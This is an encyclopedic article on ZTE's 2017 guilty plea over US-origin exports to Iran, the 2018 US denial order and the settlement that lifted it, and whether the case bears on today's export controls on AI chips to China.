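# ZTE: the 2018 US export ban, its bearing on AI chip controls, and the company's AI business

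## ZTE, its sales to Iran and the guilty plea of 2017

ZTE Corporation (中兴通讯), founded in 1985, is a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker based in Shenzhen. It builds mobile and fixed-line networks for telephone companies, sells phones and home routers, and supplies servers and data-centre equipment, which are a growing part of its business. Its shares have traded in Shenzhen since November 1997 and in Hong Kong since December 2004. ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of RMB133.9 billion.

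Outside the telecom industry, ZTE is best known for breaking US export law. It had contracts to build telephone networks in Iran that needed American parts, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to ship American goods there. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department cut it off from American suppliers. The ban lasted three months and still comes up in arguments over selling AI chips to China.

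### Who owns ZTE

Journalists, scholars and politicians have called ZTE state-owned, state-linked and private, and the company's structure gives some support to each description. Its largest shareholder is Zhongxingxin Telecom, a holding company founded in 1993. Zhongxingxin held 20.09% of ZTE at the end of 2025 and, according to ZTE's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), the same share on 30 June 2026. The next-largest registered shareholder, with 15.73%, is a nominee company that holds Hong Kong shares for many investors.

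Zhongxingxin itself has four owners. Xi'an Microelectronics, a state research institute that works on integrated circuits and computers and belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, has 34%. Shenzhen Aerospace Guangyu, a state enterprise from another aerospace group, has 14.5%. Zhongxing WXT, a private company whose legal representative is ZTE's founder, Hou Weigui, has 49%. Guoxing Ruike, an investment partnership, has the remaining 2.5%. The two state bodies together hold 48.5%, so neither they nor the private company has the majority needed to pass an ordinary resolution. ZTE concludes from this that neither Zhongxingxin nor ZTE itself has a "de facto controller", although it still describes Zhongxingxin as its controlling shareholder.

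The balance between state and private ownership was different in 2012, when the Iran story broke. In *Beyond Ownership*, a law-review article on Chinese state capitalism, Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) found that Zhongxingxin then held 30.76% of ZTE and that Aerospace Guangyu held 17% of Zhongxingxin. That gave state bodies 51% of the holding company, which ZTE's 2012 annual report listed as "state-owned". But the state shareholders did not run the business. Under an arrangement that Zhongxingxin dates to 1993, they contracted management out to the private minority shareholders, who guaranteed them a minimum rate of return. Milhaupt and Zheng think that share ownership generally reveals very little about how much control the Chinese state has over a company.

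Other writers use other labels. In an academic case study of ZTE, Li and Cheong give its official classification as a "state-holding enterprise". Hawes and Li (2016), in *Transparency and Opaqueness in the Chinese ICT Sector*, call it a mixed-ownership firm, distinct from both state-controlled carriers such as China Mobile and its privately controlled rival, Huawei. Reuters, in a 2012 story that NDTV ran as *Chinese firm helps Iran spy on citizens*, wrote that ZTE was publicly traded but that its largest shareholder was a state-owned enterprise, which was fair at the time. "State-linked" is probably the safest short description today. Counting only their share of the holding company's stake, the two aerospace bodies had an indirect interest of about 16% in ZTE in 2012 and a little under 10% in 2025.

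ZTE's ownership mattered politically, and a US House committee investigated ZTE and Huawei as possible security risks in 2012. But the export case would have gone the same way against a wholly private firm, because the rules ZTE broke apply regardless of who owns the exporter.

### How US export law reaches a Chinese company

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting commercial and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which continue to apply to an item after it leaves the US. An American chip that a distributor ships to Shenzhen is therefore still subject to the EAR after delivery. If the buyer builds it into a base station and sends the station to Iran, this re-export can require a US licence, much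 as a direct shipment from California would. Some goods made entirely abroad also fall under the EAR. The law firm Steptoe explained in 2016 that this can happen when the American technology or plant used to make them is itself under national-security controls.

A company can therefore break American law without doing anything on American soil. Punishing such a company is harder, because BIS has no inspectors in Shenzhen warehouses. But BIS has authority over the company's suppliers, and ZTE had large dealings with American ones, including Qualcomm, Microsoft and IBM.

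BIS can use that authority to put an organisation on the Entity List, which bars anyone from sending it items subject to the EAR without a BIS licence. It can also penalise a violator with a denial order, which bars the violator from taking part in any transaction in such items and bars others from supplying it with them.

| | Entity List | Denial order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on it | Companies, institutes and individuals, mostly outside the United States | A company or individual, American or foreign, with a case against it |
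| Why | The US government judges that they act against its national security or foreign policy interests | As a rule, a violation of export law that BIS has proved or the company has admitted |
| Licences | Available in principle; BIS grants or refuses them | None in the ordinary course |
| Who else must obey | Anyone, in any country, who would send the listed party an item under the EAR | Anyone, in any country, who would supply the party with such an item or service one it already has |

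Licensing is the difference in the table that matters most to a manufacturer. BIS can put a company on the Entity List and still license some or nearly all of its trade. A denial order has no such option, and it covers repairs and software updates as well as new parts. BIS can, however, suspend a denial order so that it takes effect only if the company breaks the terms of its settlement. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List first and imposed a suspended denial order a year later.

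### The contracts with Iran

In March 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE had sold Telecommunication Company of Iran (TCI) a system that could monitor landline, mobile and internet communications. The story, which Business Standard printed as *Chinese firms help Iran spy*, drew on interviews and contract documents. The system was part of a €98.6 million ($130.6 million) contract for network equipment signed in December 2010. TCI had a near monopoly on Iranian landlines, and much of the country's internet traffic had to pass through its network. The Iranian government and a private consortium with reported ties to the Revolutionary Guards owned TCI.

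ZTE called the product a "turnkey solution for lawful interception". Many governments require telephone companies to install similar systems so that the police can tap lines, but the buyer in this case alarmed critics. The Next Web's *China's ZTE scales back in Iran following monitoring accusations* (2012) reported that about a week later ZTE said it would pull back from Iran, and its president told a press conference that this would not hurt sales.

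A second Reuters report that year described a contract worth only €8 million, dated 30 June 2011, between ZTE, a Chinese trading firm and a unit of the consortium that controlled TCI. ZTE agreed to ship millions of dollars' worth of American computer equipment that was under US embargo, according to *China's ZTE planned U.S. computer sale to Iran*, the version of the report published by International Business Times. Prosecutors later charged ZTE over the American goods, not with helping Iran to watch its citizens.

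ZTE later faced a similar controversy in Venezuela over the "fatherland card" (carnet de la patria), a smart identity card that the government increasingly tied to subsidised food, health care and other social programmes. Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database* dates ZTE's help with such a system to as early as 2008. In 2017, as part of a $70 million national-security programme, the government hired ZTE to build a mobile payment system for the card and a database of citizens' personal information, which the state operator Cantv would manage. A Reuters investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2018), drew on confidential contracts and interviews with dozens of current and former employees of ZTE, Cantv and the government. Critics feared that officials would ration basic services by political loyalty. Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news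 of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018) says that Venezuelans had voiced this fear months before the Reuters story appeared, and that the story prompted US inquiries into ZTE's role. The controversy concerned human rights and was separate from the export case. US sanctions on Venezuela at the time mainly targeted business with President Maduro and other top officials, and did not restrict regular commerce.

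*ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, the US Department of Justice's March 2017 announcement, gives the fullest official account of ZTE's business in Iran. According to the department, ZTE shipped about $32 million of US-origin items to Iran between January 2010 and January 2016, directly or through another company, without the required licences. The items were used in two projects to build cellular and landline networks. The department did not name the customers. It dated the contracts to December 2010, the same month as the TCI order, but valued each at hundreds of millions of dollars, well above the figure in the Reuters documents. The US-origin items made up a small share of that value, but neither project could be completed without them.

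After the first Reuters story, ZTE stopped sending new American equipment to Iran. By November 2013 it had resumed business with Iran, and in 2014 it began shipping American goods there again (the department's text gives January in one place and July in another). By then a grand jury was investigating its exports, in a case the Justice Department shared with the FBI, BIS and the Department of Homeland Security.

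ZTE also hid the new sales from its outside lawyers and from the forensic accounting firm they had brought in to review its trade with sanctioned countries. At meetings from late 2014 to early 2016, the outside lawyers assured investigators that the Iranian business had ended, which the lawyers believed. One of ZTE's in-house lawyers gave investigators a similar assurance in July 2015. Meanwhile, a team of about 13 employees removed records of the resumed sales from the databases that the accountants were examining. ZTE eventually told its outside lawyers what it had done, and they informed the government with the company's permission.

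### The Entity List and the internal documents

On 8 March 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed four organisations on the Entity List: ZTE, its Chinese affiliate ZTE Kangxun, a Chinese company called Beijing 8-Star, and an Iranian affiliate, ZTE Parsian. Its rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2016), contains the usual finding that they were acting contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. Sending any of them an item under the EAR now required a licence. *U.S. Restricts Exports and Reexports to ZTE* (2016), a client note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, pointed out that this applied to non-American sellers too. The requirement also covered transactions in which one of the four was the purchaser or end user, so sellers could not avoid it by using a middleman.

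Commerce published two internal ZTE documents with the listing and named them as the main basis for it. Iran Watch's *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities* (2016) reproduces both. One is a report on reorganising how the company handled export controls, and the other is a "Proposal for Import and Export Control Risk Avoidance". They describe a plan to get controlled goods to sanctioned countries through companies that ZTE controlled but that would look separate from it. The US Department of Justice later described a September 2011 memo, signed by four senior managers, that proposed the same thing.

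Papers like these are rare in export cases. BIS can fine a company for breaking the EAR by accident, for example by misreading a classification or failing to notice that a component is American. A criminal conviction requires proof that the company acted wilfully, which is often hard to find. The papers supplied that proof, because ZTE's managers had written that US law restricted the trade, that breaking it exposed the company to risk, and that the answer was to conceal ZTE's part in the sales. After that, ZTE could hardly plead ignorance or blame a rogue sales office. The memo also came six months before the first Reuters report, so nobody can explain the scheme as a panicked reaction to bad publicity.

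The full licence requirement lasted barely two weeks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *ZTE Is Assessed $1.19 Billion*, BIS issued a temporary general licence on 24 March 2016, which let suppliers keep dealing with ZTE without applying case by case. BIS extended it several times, and it lasted until ZTE came off the list on 29 March 2017. American parts therefore kept arriving in Shenzhen for almost the whole year that ZTE spent on the Entity List, but BIS could have refused any of the extensions. Lawyers at Steptoe regarded the listing and the licence together as leverage to get ZTE to cooperate. The Benton Institute's news summary, *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*, likewise says the threatened cutoff brought ZTE forward to negotiate.

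That reading fits the dates. ZTE resumed shipments to Iran while under criminal investigation and continued them until January 2016. A year after BIS put its supplies at risk, the company had agreed to plead guilty. The documents must have added to the pressure, but they were published at the same time as the listing, so it is hard to say how much came from each.

### The plea and the settlement

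On 7 March 2017, ZTE and the US government announced that ZTE had agreed to plead guilty to obstructing justice, making a material false statement, and conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. ZTE settled at the same time with BIS and with the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the sanctions on Iran. The BIS settlement covered 380 violations of the EAR. The case also included shipments to North Korea, according to a note from the law firm Wiley, *ZTE Agrees to Pay up to $1.19 Billion* (2017), though the Justice Department left these out of its summary of the crimes.

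Headlines that week reported the penalty as $430 million, almost $900 million or $1.19 billion. All three figures are correct but measure different things.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine (Justice Department) | $286,992,532 |
| Criminal forfeiture (Justice Department) | $143,496,266 |
| Civil penalty (OFAC) | $100,871,266 |
| Civil penalty, payable (BIS) | $361,000,000 |
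| **To be paid** | **$892,360,064** |
| Civil penalty, suspended (BIS) | $300,000,000 |
| **Full penalty** | **$1,192,360,064** |

The two criminal sums make up the $430 million. ZTE would owe the suspended $300 million only if it broke its agreement with BIS during the next seven years. Even without the suspended amount, ZTE had to pay about 28 times the value of the American goods it had shipped to Iran. That sum looks less disproportionate next to two contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. The US Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) called the BIS portion the largest civil penalty in the bureau's history.

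The settlement also put ZTE under supervision. In the criminal case, the plea agreement imposed three years of corporate probation, during which an independent monitor would review the company's export compliance and report on it. Separately, BIS required audits and other compliance measures and imposed a seven-year denial of export privileges, suspended for as long as ZTE kept to the agreement (Skadden, *US Announces Record-Setting Penalties for Violations of Export Controls and Economic Sanctions*, 2017). Only BIS, not the court, could cut off ZTE's supplies. Both the probation and the denial period were extended in 2018.

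ZTE (2017) told investors that the OFAC settlement took effect immediately, while BIS would not issue its order until the court had approved the plea. ZTE entered the plea later that month before Judge Ed Kinkeade in the Northern District of Texas. On 29 March BIS took ZTE and ZTE Kangxun off the Entity List and, as JD Supra's *ZTE Corporation to Be Removed* (2017) notes, added ZTE's former chief executive, Shi Lirong. ZTE could again buy American parts on the same terms as other Chinese companies, but only while the denial order stayed suspended. BIS activated the order in April 2018.

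## The 2018 export ban and the settlement that lifted it

On 15 April 2018, BIS banned US exports to ZTE instead of fining it again because, it said, the company had lied about punishing the employees responsible for its earlier sales to Iran. BIS did not accuse ZTE of new sales to Iran, though press reports often blurred the distinction.

### The false letters

ZTE made its claims in two letters to the US government, which together covered 39 people. In the first, dated 30 November 2016, ZTE described disciplinary measures it had taken or would soon take. In the second, dated 20 July 2017, four months into its seven-year probationary period with BIS, ZTE said it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. American agents had wanted to interview nearly all of the nine, and three had belonged to the team that removed evidence from ZTE's records.

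In February 2018 BIS asked for a status report on all the employees concerned, including their pay and bonuses. On 6 March ZTE's outside lawyers admitted in a conference call that the company's earlier letters to the government contained false statements. According to BIS's activation order in the Federal Register (2018), ZTE issued the promised letters of reprimand only about a month after BIS asked for the report. All but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses, although ZTE had told the government it would reduce some of the bonuses.

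ZTE argued that it would not have deliberately risked a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some reprimands and cutting some bonuses. It asked BIS to wait until an internal investigation could explain what had happened. The argument is reasonable, and simple negligence may be part of the explanation. But Richard Majauskas, the BIS official who signed the order, thought ZTE's motives were irrelevant, since the company had already taken irrational risks by lying to the officials investigating it. He also chose not to simply collect the suspended $300 million, because ZTE had paid $892 million in 2017 and still had not told the truth, and he doubted that a further payment about a third as large would reform it.

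ZTE sent the November 2016 letter before the settlement, so sending it could not have violated the settlement. BIS therefore relied mainly on the July 2017 letter. BIS also said that under the EAR, statements made to investigators remain in effect until the company corrects them in writing, which ZTE did not begin to do until March 2018.

### What the order prohibited

The order applied to ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun, and to their directors, employees and agents when acting for them. It barred them all until 13 March 2025 from buying, using, storing, selling or financing items exported from the United States and subject to the EAR, negotiating for those items, or applying for a licence to get them.

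Like any denial order, it also barred everyone else from supplying the two companies with items subject to the EAR, servicing the ones they already had, or acquiring from them any item that had been exported from the United States. Servicing included installation and testing as well as repairs. The ban also covered servicing equipment with no American content if the technician needed an American tool or program to do the work.

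Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, described two limits on the order. Suppliers could still sell ZTE foreign goods that fell outside US jurisdiction, and other ZTE subsidiaries could still buy American goods if they did not pass them to the two companies named in the order or act on those companies' behalf. Neither limit helped ZTE much, because it depended heavily on American products and software. The order also applied to deals already in progress, including those for which a supplier had taken payment.

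BIS could in theory authorise exceptions, and Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018) noted that BIS was still reviewing requests for them in June. There was no general licence like the one that had let suppliers keep shipping parts to ZTE in 2016.

### The damage to ZTE and its suppliers

Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE ground to a halt within weeks because it could not get the chips and other components it needed for network equipment and phones. American suppliers provided an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in its hardware, according to Fox Business' *Can Acacia Communications Survive the ZTE Disaster?* The article attributes the whole share to "fiber companies", but the figure probably describes American suppliers in general.

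Losing a quarter of its components is enough to stop a company, because it cannot sell a base station or phone with those parts missing. A manufacturer can redesign a product around another supplier's chip, if one exists, but that takes far longer than a few weeks. ZTE also lost software and support, which affected equipment it had already built.

The American company hit hardest was probably Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts maker of optical components. Benzinga reported that ZTE accounted for 30% of Acacia's revenue in 2017. Its shares fell 36% on 16 April, the first trading day after the order. Oclaro, another optical supplier, got about 18% of its sales from ZTE, and its shares fell by as much as 18% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Optical Stocks Tumble as Customer ZTE Runs Afoul of U.S. Govt* (2018).

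Acacia's losses were smaller than the fall in its share price suggested. Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications bracing for Chinese ban* reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue to be $7 million to $13 million below the first quarter's $72.9 million, a drop of 10 to 18%. Acacia also had to write off some inventory. Once trade with ZTE resumed, Acacia forecast third-quarter revenue of $86 million to $94 million, including about $14 million from ZTE. By then its shares, which had dropped from above $40 to below $27, had recovered to about $38, according to the Worcester Business Journal.

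Qualcomm also lost ZTE's business during the ban, but it is far larger than Acacia and has many other phone makers as customers. Its Snapdragon processors still power ZTE's high-end phones, according to the Reuters article *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025).

### Trump's reversal

On 13 May 2018, four weeks after the order, President Trump announced on Twitter that he and President Xi were working together to get ZTE "back into business, fast". His stated reason was "Too many jobs in China lost", and he said the Commerce Department had been instructed accordingly. The United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time.

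Critics concluded that Trump had traded away a law-enforcement decision. Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement*, a commentary for corporate compliance officers, called the episode "crony capitalism" and said that Trump had overruled the regulators in an effort to win trade concessions from China. International Enforcement Law Reporter, a legal journal, titled its 2018 article *Trump Reverses ZTE Penalties in Exchange for Trade Concessions*.

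The Commerce Department presented the June settlement as a tougher punishment. Its *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* described the penalties as the harshest and the compliance measures as the strictest "ever imposed in such a case". It said the aim was to change ZTE's behaviour, and that the department's own compliance team inside the company would detect violations much faster. This argument has some merit, because a ban that destroyed ZTE would have left nobody to supervise, and BIS could have collected only another $300 million under the 2017 agreement.

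Although the settlement was harsher than the one from 2017, it was milder than the ban, which ZTE had said could destroy the company and paid $1 billion to escape. The settlement is also hard to reconcile with BIS's reasoning in April, when Majauskas argued that a further fine was unlikely to reform ZTE. The new fine was $1 billion rather than $300 million, and BIS added close supervision, but ZTE's conduct had not changed in the four weeks before Trump's message. Trump's stated reason was Chinese jobs, which had no bearing on whether ZTE could be trusted.

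The two readings are therefore compatible. Politics better explains why the government reopened the case, and the Commerce Department's argument helps explain the terms it then demanded. It is harder to show that China gave anything specific in return. Neither Trump's message nor the settlement mentions a Chinese concession, so "in exchange for" is a plausible inference from the timing.

### The terms of June 2018

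ZTE and BIS signed the new agreement on 7 June, and BIS approved it the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* replaced the BIS settlement of 2017 but left the criminal plea in place. Its main terms were these:

| What ZTE had to do | Deadline or duration |
|---|---|
| Pay $1 billion to the Commerce Department | 60 days |
| Put $400 million in escrow at a US bank | 90 days, then held for ten years |
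| Replace the entire boards of ZTE and ZTE Kangxun | 30 days |
| Dismiss all executives at or above senior vice-president, and any others responsible for the violations | 30 days |
| Hire a special compliance coordinator chosen by BIS | 30 days, for ten years |
| Tell BIS about all Chinese government ownership and control | 90 days |
| Publish the export classification of every item it handles that is subject to the EAR | 180 days |
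| Submit nine audits of its export compliance | Yearly; the first was already complete |
| Accept a new denial order, suspended | Ten years |

The agreement also required ZTE to keep its export records accessible from the United States and to hold two public symposia in China on obeying American export rules. American officials could check how ZTE used controlled goods inside China without following the usual arrangement between the two countries' commerce ministries. ZTE could still withhold documents as Chinese state secrets, but it had to list them and ask Beijing for permission to release them.

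ZTE pays the special compliance coordinator and a staff of at least six but cannot dismiss them. They have access to all personnel, records and facilities related to export compliance, and the coordinator reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board. Radical Compliance doubted that one person could serve both BIS and ZTE, especially when a president might give up the position in a deal. The agreement gives BIS the final word in any dispute between ZTE and the coordinator, which partly addresses the concern about serving both sides but doesn't stop a president from bargaining away the position.

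The new suspended denial order is stricter than the old one. If BIS activates it, the ban lasts ten years from the date BIS finds a breach, so a breach found in 2027 could keep ZTE from American suppliers until 2037. ZTE gave up any right to appeal. BIS can also take some or all of the $400 million and revoke any export licence in which ZTE has an interest, including the one a ZTE unit now holds for Nvidia's H200 AI chips.

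Some senators tried to stop the deal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the ban on 13 July 2018, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow account. The bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) puts the total BIS penalty at $1.761 billion, made up of $361 million paid in 2017, the new $1 billion and the $400 million in escrow.

ZTE paid $892 million in 2017, including the criminal and Treasury penalties, and $1 billion in 2018, for a total of about $1.89 billion. Akin Gump's total of $2.29 billion includes the escrow, which ZTE gets back in 2028 if it complies with the agreement. In 2022 the judge in the criminal case wrote that the suspended $300 million from 2017 had also been imposed. That amount probably should not be added to the total, because BIS's accounts contain no separate payment of it and the 2018 agreement replaced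 the one under which ZTE would have owed it.

### Two overseers

From 2018 to 2022 ZTE had two American overseers, and news reports sometimes call both "the monitor". A court monitor, required by ZTE's guilty plea, reported to Judge Ed Kinkeade in Texas. The June 2018 settlement added a special compliance coordinator, who reports to BIS.

The court monitor was due to leave in 2020. In October 2018 Kinkeade found that the false statements about discipline had also violated ZTE's criminal probation. He extended the probation by two years and the monitor's term to 22 March 2022, and gave the monitor the same powers as the Commerce Department's overseer, as Caixin's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018) reported.

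A second alleged violation emerged before the extended probation ended. In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, the former director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey, for conspiracy to commit visa fraud between 2014 and 2018. Prosecutors alleged that Yu and a Georgia Tech professor had brought Chinese scientists to the United States on visas that required them to work at the university, while they actually worked for ZTE. According to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*, the professor pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge ZTE. But ZTE had promised in its plea agreement that it and its subsidiaries would not commit a felony during probation, so Kinkeade held a hearing.

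In *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Kinkeade, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, found the allegations true on the balance of probabilities, the standard for probation cases. Door records showed that the scientists were rarely, and in some cases never, in the Atlanta laboratory, while ZTE was paying for apartments near its own. ZTE's parent company in China had approved the spending. ZTE argued that Georgia Tech had filled in the visa forms and that a parent company is not liable for what its subsidiaries do, but Kinkeade rejected both arguments.

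He nevertheless let the probation end that day. He accepted that ZTE had new management and that its compliance programme, virtually non-existent in 2017, had improved, largely thanks to the monitor, but he summed up the company's compliance record as "sometimes". He also doubted that he had any power left, because ZTE had already received the maximum fine and five years of probation, and it was unclear whether the law allowed him to sentence it again. A judge cannot imprison a corporation for breaking probation, as he could a person, and Kinkeade thought that this encouraged a "cavalier attitude".

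The ruling also raises doubts about the 2018 change of management. Kinkeade wrote that the departing executives had chosen their own successors. The monitor had told him that many of the dismissed executives were still involved in ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates, which seems inconsistent with the settlement's ban on rehiring them. But ZTE's lawyer told the court that in 2020 the same monitor had recognised "a sea change" in the company's commitment to compliance.

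The monitor was also concerned that some affiliates lacked compliance programmes, that ZTE had failed to correct improper exports, and that its compliance software was unreliable. Kinkeade left these three concerns to the Justice Department and the special compliance coordinator. The coordinator's term, like the rest of the BIS agreement, runs until June 2028.

### The bribery investigation

In December 2025 Freifeld and Lynch reported that ZTE might pay the US government more than $1 billion to settle allegations of foreign bribery. One of their two unnamed sources said the figure could reach $2 billion or more. ZTE's profit in 2024 was $1.16 billion. The Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had broken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids paying foreign officials to win business, in South America and elsewhere, and one source mentioned Venezuela. ZTE confirmed it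 was in talks with the department, and its Hong Kong shares fell more than 12%.

In 2015 the ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund had already linked ZTE to corruption allegations in 18 countries and recommended that the fund exclude the company.

One of the sources also said that the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to decide whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. The agreement is about export controls and, as Radical Compliance noted at the time, does not mention bribery law. But it requires ZTE to comply with the 2017 plea agreement, which prohibited any federal felony during ZTE's probation from March 2017 to March 2022. Foreign bribery can be a felony, so BIS could treat a bribe as a breach even if it involved no American goods.

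Whether a bribe violated the agreement may depend on its date. The most recent act that the Justice Department had found took place in 2018, according to one of the sources, who did not give the month. BIS's ten-year period began on 8 June 2018. A bribe after that date would clearly fall within the agreement, but ZTE could argue that an earlier one did not count. This also makes a deal with the Justice Department risky for ZTE, since admitting to a bribe in late 2018 would give BIS evidence of a violation. Any settlement would probably have to involve both the Justice and Commerce departments, and Freifeld and Lynch's sources said it would also need Beijing's approval.

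A breach would not automatically bring back the ban, because the agreement lets BIS choose the penalty. BIS did not reinstate the ban after the visa-fraud ruling, although the ruling found a felony conspiracy that lasted until October 2018 and could have been grounds for reinstating it. As of early December 2026, neither department appears to have announced an outcome in the bribery case.

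## Is the ZTE case a precedent for controls on AI chips?

The ZTE case is not a legal precedent for controls on AI chips. BIS banned nearly all American exports to ZTE in 2018 because the company had broken a settlement. The AI chip controls, which BIS introduced on 7 October 2022, restrict a class of technology, whether or not the buyer has broken any rules.

Under these controls, an AI chip needs a licence for China if its performance exceeds limits that BIS sets. The 2022 limits combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and they covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed versions for China that fell just below the limits, and BIS rewrote the rules in October 2023 to cover those too. A Chinese cloud company needs a licence whether or not it has a conviction. If it has not been accused of a violation, it cannot get the restriction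 lifted through a settlement, as ZTE did.

The restrictions on Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, fall between these two cases.

| | ZTE ban (2018) | Huawei restrictions (2019–20) | AI chip controls (since 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Two named companies | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Chips above set performance limits |
| Reason | Breach of a settlement | Threat to US security, with an indictment as evidence | Military uses of the technology |
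| Licences | None in the ordinary course | Possible; BIS granted many | Possible; easier for some chips since January 2026 |
| How it can end | A new settlement | Removal from the Entity List | A change in the rules |

Controls on organisations and controls on technology can apply to the same sale. When BIS relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Chinese organisations on the Entity List remained under separate restrictions. One of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University, still bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier that October, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). ZTE left the Entity List in 2017 and can apply to buy H200s like any other Chinese buyer.

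American officials do not seem to cite ZTE as their model for the chip controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning for the controls in a speech three weeks before BIS issued them. His example of what export controls could achieve was the campaign against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Commentators who call ZTE a precedent usually use the word loosely, not in its legal sense, to mean that the case showed how much damage the United States could do, how readily a president would give up a control, or how China would respond.

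### Chokepoints and the test of Huawei

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of this kind of power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks for money and information tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it. The state can monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

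A chokepoint is an input that one country or a few firms control and that others cannot soon replace. American chips were a chokepoint for ZTE, whose operations stopped within weeks of the ban, but BIS lifted the ban before it was clear whether the company would collapse or eventually find other suppliers.

Huawei has been under restrictions for seven years and is a better test. BIS put it and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, citing a federal indictment over its business in Iran. The listing left a large gap because the phone processors that Huawei designed contained too little American content to fall under the EAR. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, could therefore keep making them for Huawei in Taiwan.

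BIS closed the gap by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export control to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. In May 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips that Huawei had designed and that a foreign factory made using American tools or software, as practically every advanced chip factory does. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to those as well. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

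The damage to Huawei was severe. It sold its Honor phone brand in late 2020, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from RMB891 billion to RMB637 billion. But in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to RMB862 billion.

Huawei's size, in-house chip designers and stockpile of parts helped it survive. It was much bigger than ZTE, which had almost no time to prepare. BIS also allowed Huawei some supplies. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the bureau approved licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, although not all of these goods were necessarily delivered. The two cases suggest that a sudden and nearly total ban can halt a company that depends on American parts, while a partial ban gives a strong company time to adapt.

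ZTE had pleaded guilty before BIS banned it, whereas Huawei spent seven years under restrictions before any verdict. On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and conspiring to steal trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering. An acquittal on every count would not have restored Huawei's supplies, because a company can be on the Entity List without being convicted.

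The restrictions on Huawei are also legally closer than the ZTE ban to the AI chip controls. The 2022 rules, like the Huawei restrictions, use their own versions of the foreign direct product rule, which lets them cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

The AI chip controls, by contrast, are meant to limit how much computing power China has, and they can work without putting a Chinese AI company out of business. By that measure, the results look better for Washington than Huawei's recovery implies. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) pointed out that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 server outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 on one benchmark but needs more than five times as many chips. The committee, which opposes chip sales to China, said that what mattered was total computing power and that China remained far behind.

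AI computing is also easier to obtain indirectly than telephone parts were, and the ZTE ban offers little guidance on how to prevent that. ZTE needed American chips inside each base station, but an AI developer can rent time on chips that somebody else owns, as Northwestern Polytechnical did under five contracts in 2026. In November BIS issued a rule against Chinese companies leasing Nvidia computing power in third countries, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

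### What Congress did about ZTE

Critics of Trump's 2018 reversal worried that presidents would start trading export controls for other things. On 7 June 2018, the day ZTE signed its new settlement, senators Chuck Schumer, Marco Rubio, Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have restored the penalties on ZTE. It would also have barred federal agencies from buying or leasing the company's equipment, or subsidising it through grants and loans. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, Rubio complained that the settlement might stop ZTE selling to Iran but would do nothing about espionage.

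The Senate passed the bill with the amendment on 18 June, by 85 votes to 10. The House version did not restore the ban, and the White House lobbied against restoring it. In July, negotiators from the two chambers dropped the part that would have restored the ban. Trump signed the final act on 13 August 2018.

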